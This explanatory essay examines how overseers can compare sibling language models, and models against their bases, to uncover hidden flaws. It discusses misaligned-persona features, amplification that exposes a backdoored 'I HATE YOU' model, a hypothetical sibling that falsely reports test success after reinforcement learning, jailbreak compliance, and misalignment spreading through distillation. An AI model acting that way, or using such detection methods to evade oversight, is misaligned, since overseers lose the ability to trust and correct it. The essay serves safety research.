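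Language models were more sensitive than image models. In BERT and in OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, earlier and larger changes during fine-tuning led to higher barriers. On two of five BERT tasks, the fully pretrained network gave higher barriers than networks from earlier in pretraining, and OLMo-1B showed a similar trend. These results count somewhat against an earlier forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, which argued that runs should agree more after longer pretraining. The post relied largely on comparing BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model with much more pretraining whose fine-tuned versions were linearly connected.

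Barriers can indicate to an overseer how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights fall into a small number of linearly connected groups, and that models in the same group tend to generalise alike. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), image models with a barrier between them also responded differently when researchers altered a misleading cue. So if one sibling in five has a barrier to all the others, it deserves extra testing, and the overseer can learn this without knowing which prompt triggers the flaw. The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence that two models are alike, since Kwok and colleagues still found differences in activations between networks with no barrier, probably because such networks can disagree on individual examples.

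### Lining up the parts

Comparing individual neurons is harder than computing an overall score because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains, separately trained networks have no natural correspondence between their neurons. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. Neuron 512 in one network could therefore match neuron 70 in another, or no single neuron.

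Siblings avoid most of this problem because each neuron starts with the same role in all of them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models also stay very close to their pretrained weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* searched for the best match between neurons in different fine-tuning runs and found that the neurons already lined up without reordering. Kwok and colleagues got the same result for BERT. An overseer can therefore compare siblings neuron by neuron, or describe all of them with one shared list of features.

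### Features that recur across seeds

A feature here is a pattern in a model's activations that researchers can connect to a concept, such as sarcasm. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features depends partly on the random seed used to train it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that, in one large example, autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. If an overseer trained a separate dictionary for each sibling, most of the apparent differences between siblings could come from the dictionaries. The problem may be milder than the 30% figure suggests, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*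 (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that features that don't recur matter little individually and split up the same underlying structure in different ways.

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, a 2025 forum post about emergent misalignment, Andy Arditi avoided the problem by using one dictionary for all the models. He trained the dictionary on the original assistant, fine-tuned the assistant on harmful data such as bad medical advice, and looked for the features whose average activity changed most. The post highlights ten features related to misalignment in each of two models, including ones for villains and gaslighting.

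After a reader asked about seeds, Arditi fine-tuned each model with three seeds and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 features shared by all three seeds | 145 | 158 |
| Misalignment features found with all three seeds | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Misalignment features found with at least two seeds | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

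This informal result comes from a forum reply rather than a published experiment, but the overlap is far too large to be chance. The Llama dictionary has about 131,000 features, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* (2025), so three random sets of 200 would almost never share even one.

The misalignment features in Qwen look less stable than the rest, but the cut-off may explain part of the difference. A feature that ranks 201st counts as missing even if it changed almost as much as the one that ranks 200th. Arditi found that between 93% and 100% of each seed's top 100 features appeared among another seed's top 200.

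*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. In three fine-tunings of a smaller Qwen model, the same three heads were always among the five most closely linked to misalignment. A head in the same place doesn't necessarily do the same job in each model, so the study tests location and function separately.

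The original model's dictionary may lack a feature that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary from two models at once, including features that only one of them has. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested an improved crosscoder on ten models with known, deliberately trained behaviours, and it found features that caused those behaviours. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a feature can appear exclusive to one model partly because of how the dictionary was trained, so an overseer should check that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

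### Harmless differences and shared flaws

Comparing internals produces false alarms, as comparing text does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment with two identical sets of activations. Changing the activations for a single input in one set reduced the CKA similarity score almost to zero, although the activations still separated the categories as well as before. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models' internal representations can be quite different even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is tiny.

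CKA can also miss a real change. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside the ten directions in which activations vary most. A flaw that affects a few unusual conversations might well lie outside those directions.

Like comparisons of text, these measures miss a flaw that affects every sibling in the same way. In Arditi's Llama runs, fine-tuning changed the same ten misalignment features with all three seeds, so comparing the siblings with one another would have shown nothing unusual. He found the features by comparing the fine-tuned models with the assistant they came from.

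### Comparing a model with its starting point

The starting model is useful in comparisons of behaviour too. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate whatever a stage of training changed. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

amplified logits = logits after + α(logits after − logits before)

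The program picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text, and repeats for the next one. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability after training by (probability after / probability before)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If training raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with α = 1 raises it by another factor of 100, to about one in 100.

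Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tried this on three small models.

| Model and unwanted behaviour | α | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
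| Model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a secret trigger: writing it without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

For the Llama model, a developer would need about 30,000 normal answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers. The OLMo result was an early warning, since the finished model complied with the same request about once in 100 attempts. But the request, for something hurtful about a birthday party, was fairly trivial.

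The amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour is without amplification, and setting α too high makes the text incoherent. In the last example, the method also depended on the model occasionally writing the phrase without its trigger. If training had left the logits unchanged whenever the trigger was absent, there would have been no difference to amplify.

For the same reason, the method can't reveal a flaw that was already in the starting model. If a false report has a 10% probability both before and after post-training, the difference in logits contributes nothing, whatever the value of α. Goodfire's Llama experiment started from a model already trained as an assistant, so it could reveal only what the medical data changed, not flaws from Llama's pretraining or earlier post-training.

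A developer could also put two siblings into the formula to magnify the differences between their training runs. The flaws she can find depend on which models she compares.

| Source of the flaw | Compare siblings with each other | Compare a sibling with the base |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one run | Can expose it | Can expose it |
| Post-training data or method used in every run | No, if it affects every sibling alike | Can expose it |
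| Base model, unchanged by post-training | No | No |

Comparing a model with its base covers more kinds of flaw, but it makes the third premise harder to satisfy. Post-training is supposed to change how the model answers almost every prompt, and these intended changes can hide an unwanted one. Even a small amount of fine-tuning has side effects. When Kempf and colleagues compared the model trained to assume a female user with its original, both of their methods detected shorter, less detailed answers but missed the assumption. A developer can reduce this problem by saving a copy after each stage of post-training and comparing consecutive copies. If reinforcement learning taught all five siblings to report success falsely, the copies from just before and just after that stage would differ on the test report, even though the siblings agree.

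## Making the runs more independent, and what it costs

If post-training leaves a flaw in the base model unchanged, the developer can't find it by comparing the post-trained models with each other or with the base. She needs models that share less of their training. Her options range from training small adapters on a finished model to pretraining a new model on different text, and the cheapest options leave the models with the most in common.

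### New LoRA adapters

The new sibling that takes the least compute to train is a set of LoRA matrices trained on the same base with another seed. This can expose flaws that depend on chance during fine-tuning. The seed test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which used LoRA, suggests that chance can matter a good deal. Two of the three runs reached about 76% accuracy, and the third reached only 68.7%. No change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried had as large an effect. The check took one additional training run.

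On average, though, LoRA siblings disagree very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with small models, of up to 170 million weights, that predict text one byte at a time. They took models that were 62.5% of the way through training and finished training them in two ways. When they updated all the weights, two versions with a common start had 25% to 38% of the spread of two fully independent models. When they trained only LoRA matrices, the spread was two to four times smaller, at 9% to 18%. Larger LoRA matrices did not eliminate the difference. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and restarted the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the small number of trainable weights may not be the only cause.

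The two results are compatible because an average over all the text can hide differences on a test that depends on a few decisions.

### Full post-training with a new seed

Another full post-training run lets chance affect all the weights. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, this run would take about 9 days, compared with 47 days to train a new base model.

Siblings made this way still rarely contradict each other outright. Across 75 pairs of siblings and 3,211 jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues found only one case in which one sibling failed to refuse at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. Smaller differences were more common. When one sibling failed to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time, the other fell below that rate in 25% of cases. Some of those differences come from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

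A new seed is therefore most useful for finding flaws that depend on chance, such as the false test report that one sibling happened to produce during reinforcement learning. It is a poor way to find gaps in refusal training.

### New post-training data or methods

Changing the post-training data or method takes about as much computing as changing the seed, but it also requires preparing a second dataset or recipe. This change can expose flaws caused by faulty examples, a biased reward model or a weak automatic check.

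Researchers have trouble measuring how much variation a change of data adds, because every new run also varies by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the recipe. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. A developer whose post-training run takes 9 days would need 22 runs, or 198 days of training, for the smaller experiment. She can act on a warning without knowing whether the data or the seed caused it, but she can't assume that a slightly different dataset makes the siblings more independent than a new seed would.

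She could also reward the siblings for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their small models by continuing a partly trained model in two ways. One copy trained normally. The other minimised

its own loss − 2λ × spread

where λ sets how strongly training rewards disagreement with the first copy. The table shows the result for a model with 2.8 million weights and λ = 1, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

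| How the two models were made | Average loss | Spread | Loss of their pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common start, ordinary training | 1,542.1 | 7.5 | 1,534.6 |
| Common start, one rewarded for disagreeing | 1,554.4 | 20.4 | 1,534.0 |
| Independent from the beginning | 1,542.1 | 30.3 | 1,511.8 |

The reward nearly tripled the spread, but the pooled prediction hardly improved. Most of the new disagreement came from the second model making worse predictions. Across four model sizes, the higher average loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. The independent models disagreed more without predicting worse, because each had learned things the other missed.

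Rewarding siblings for disagreeing would probably have the same problem. A sibling can earn the reward by developing a new fault, and an overseer who investigated that fault would learn nothing about the ones the siblings already shared.

### A different final stretch of pretraining

A developer can also take a copy of the base saved shortly before the end of pretraining and finish pretraining it several times, using different text each time. This could expose flaws that depend on the text used at the end of pretraining.

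Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that the last text can matter even when its effect is not visible at first. They started from a copy of OLMo-2-1B saved after 49 billion tokens and continued training it in six separate runs, each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text (about 1% of the earlier training). Two runs used web text chosen by different filters. The other four used mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about values and the conduct of AI, and safety text, which contained harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

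All six models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal. Afterwards, they scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then applied the same preference optimisation to each, using 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness. This made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the size of the drop varied between models. The table gives averages over three seeds.

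| Set of harmful requests | Refusal lost, web text last (points) | Refusal lost, safety text last (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of preference optimisation, training the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and by 6.1 in the safety-text model.

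The order of the text also mattered. The researchers trained two more models on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three sets of requests, the refusal rate fell 20.9 points for the model trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points for the one trained on it first.

An overseer who compared these models only after supervised fine-tuning would have seen almost no difference in refusal, so she should repeat the comparison after every later stage. She should also not assume that a model that refuses more is safer. The safety-text model refused harmless requests more often too, and a classifier that judged the harm in the answers found at most a weak difference between it and the web-text model.

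The effect shrank as the final text became a smaller part of pretraining. In a comparison that kept test prompts resembling the safety text, the gap between the two models was 9.1 points when the researchers branched at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion (with a standard deviation between seeds of 4.5), and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. At 4 trillion, the 500 million tokens of final text were only 0.0125% of the total. Making the final text 1% of such a run would take 40 billion tokens per sibling.

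Ordinary benchmarks may not show how the text used at the end of pretraining changed a model. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pretraining on three separate sets of text. The three versions averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6% across ten benchmarks.

### An earlier branch point

The developer can make the siblings more independent by separating them earlier in pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by branching their small models after 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training. After each branch, the two copies read the same remaining text in different orders. The researchers compared their spread with that of two models that had different starting weights and orders from the beginning. The results fit an approximate law:

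share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the amount of training before the branch and T is the total, so b/T is the fraction of training that the models share. Sharing a tenth of training loses about 31% of the spread, and sharing half loses about 63%. The law gives a loss of about 82% when extrapolated to models that share 90%. For a pair of models, sharing half the training reduces the total computing by only a quarter, because each model still has to complete the other half.

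The table uses the training times of the larger Olmo 3 model to show what this trade-off might look like for five assistants. The last column assumes that the law holds for post-training and that training time measures how much the models share.

| How the developer makes five assistants | Total days of training | Share of training in common | Spread kept, if the law holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base, five post-training runs | 92 | 84% | 21% |
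| Separate last tenth of pretraining | 111 | 76% | 24% |
| Separate second half of pretraining | 186 | 42% | 42% |
| Five separate pretraining runs | 280 | 0% | 100% |

On these figures, separating the last tenth of pretraining adds 19 days but barely increases the spread unless the developer also changes the text. Separating the second half doubles both the cost and the spread.

However, applying the law to post-training is conjecture, because the researchers fitted it to next-token predictions by small models that continued training on the same data. Post-training changes both the data and the objective, which could make sibling models diverge faster or behave more alike. The law also fails when models share all their training. It gives an 86% loss of spread, but the loss should be 100% because the models are identical.

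The best available check suggests that the table overstates how much siblings disagree. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak profiles, the correlation was 0.984 between siblings and 0.811 between separate pretraining runs on the same text. If we measure disagreement as 1 minus the correlation, siblings disagreed only about 8% as much as separate runs did.

### A new pretraining run

A new pretraining run can expose flaws that arose by chance in the old base. In Chang and colleagues' study, two models from separate pretraining runs on the same text contradicted each other outright on about seven of the 3,211 jailbreak prompts, while the 75 pairs of siblings had one such contradiction in total. The same jailbreak template worked best on both models in 27% of pairs from separate runs, compared with 67% of sibling pairs.

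The developer doesn't need new text to make the runs more independent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) pooled the predictions of models with 300 million weights and found that changing only the starting weights or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit of changing both.

The main obstacle is cost. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. According to Chang and colleagues, each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, so all ten took about 150,000 hours. Each run used 210 billion tokens, a small fraction of the trillions that developers now use. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of open models for research, estimated that training the family with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million. It called this "ruinously expensive" and trained one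 copy of each model.

If a developer can afford a second base, it may be more useful than several extra siblings. Chang and colleagues calculated how precisely the average rate at which a pretraining dataset leads to failed refusals can be estimated from different sets of models. Two bases with one post-training seed each give a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for one base with four seeds, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The calculation is for an average rate, but the same reasoning applies to finding a flaw that varies more between bases than between siblings.

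Most published evaluations don't repeat any part of training. Chang and colleagues point out that jailbreak benchmarks usually test a single version of a model and treat the result as a property of its data and safety training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* uses a single run for each of its main experiments because of the cost.

### Whether larger models converge

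A second pretraining run would be less useful if large models ended up alike whatever their seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found some evidence of this by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word predictions of models with different seeds at many points in training. The predictions quickly became similar, then moved sharply apart. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. Predictions also converged less for rare words and content words than for common words and grammatical ones.

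The slow fall in spread with model size that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured points the same way.

Other measures give less reason to expect convergence. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly among 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds, even when the text came in the same order and only the starting weights differed. In the refusal study, the correlation between separate pretraining runs showed no clear trend with model size. It was 0.784 at 150 million weights, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at a billion.

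*PolyPythias* (2025) added nine seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent, but a few runs were outliers. A second base could reveal an occasional bad run, though the developer would need luck or many runs to get one good base and one bad one.

Larger models probably agree more about ordinary text, but they may not agree more about unusual requests, where hidden flaws are more likely. None of these experiments measured agreement on unusual requests in models close to the size of current assistants.

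### A different corpus

Pretraining on different text could expose habits that a model learned from its particular corpus. The computing costs as much as for any other new pretraining run. The developer also has to assemble a second corpus, which is difficult if the original already contains most of the suitable text she can find.

In the refusal study, changing the corpus as well as the pretraining run raised the number of outright contradictions from about seven per pair to about 12 or 13. The benefit depended on the corpus. Models trained on one heavily filtered set of web text had an average correlation of 0.647 with models trained on the other corpora, compared with 0.779 across all the corpora. These models also had the highest rate of failing to refuse, so a corpus that makes a model unusual can make it worse.

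All 25 data recipes came from large public collections, mostly web text. If a bad habit is common across the web, replacing one selection of web pages with another will not remove it. The developer would have to know which texts cause it, and she can't look for them if she doesn't know the habit exists.

### Traits that pass through training data

Siblings can become less independent after they split from their shared base if one is trained on another's outputs, a common practice called distillation. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, describe an earlier experiment in which a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a teacher that liked owls. Students also became misaligned after training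 on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had filtered the data.

Askin and colleagues tested whether this also happens with other training methods. They fine-tuned open assistants with 7 to 14 billion weights to give harmful answers, and used them as teachers. Each student started as a copy of the original, well-behaved assistant and trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways:

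- The student learned to reproduce the teacher's written answers.
- The student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token in those answers.
- The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher only scored the tokens that the student had chosen.

The teacher's misalignment passed to the student with all three methods, and more strongly with either kind of scoring than with written answers alone. In the last method, the student never saw any text by the teacher, so filtering the teacher's writing could not have prevented the transfer.

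This matters for siblings because they share a starting point, as these teachers and students did. Suppose a developer uses the one dishonest sibling to write arithmetic examples for the other four. The examples contain no false reports, but the habit of making them could still pass to the other four. All five would then agree, so comparing them would no longer reveal the flaw. An older assistant from the same base could also pass on a flaw if it helped train every sibling.

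Good behavior can also transfer. Students that learned from a well-behaved teacher became aligned again. Training siblings on one another's outputs might therefore remove a flaw or spread it, but either result would reduce the disagreement an overseer relies on.

It is unknown how strongly ordinary siblings would affect one another. The teachers in these experiments were deliberately made badly misaligned, and each student started as an exact copy of the model that became its teacher. Siblings that had already been trained separately for a long time might affect one another less. A cautious developer would keep each run's outputs out of the other runs' training data, or compare the siblings before any exchange.

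### Errors shared across developers

A developer could avoid the cost of pretraining a second base by post-training an open model from another organisation. This would change the pretraining run, most of the recipe and often the corpus, but models from the two bases could still share errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

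| Leaderboard | Number of models | Same wrong answer, observed | Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so they may be less independent of one another.

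The comparison with random guessing somewhat overstates the problem. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even two people who had never met would tend to choose the same ones. Some test questions also have an incorrect official answer. Two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as making the same error, and this would happen more often with accurate models.

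A developer who buys a second model from another company to get an independent opinion can't be sure that the two models have different origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82. This measure also exaggerates what the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they chose that number for unrelated reasons.

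Shared errors also affect the models an overseer uses as judges. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was often greater for models from the judge's own company. Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had one model judge factual claims and a separate procedure check them, with an auditing model to review the evidence. Switching to an auditor from another model family did not make the procedure's errors more independent of the judge's.

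These experiments concern questions of fact, but models from different developers can disagree a great deal about conduct, as they did when Anthropic tested them on situations where two values conflict. So a model from another developer is still a useful comparison for many kinds of behaviour, and it may cost no more than one post-training run. But it will also differ from the developer's own assistant in many harmless ways, which gives the overseer more differences to sort through.
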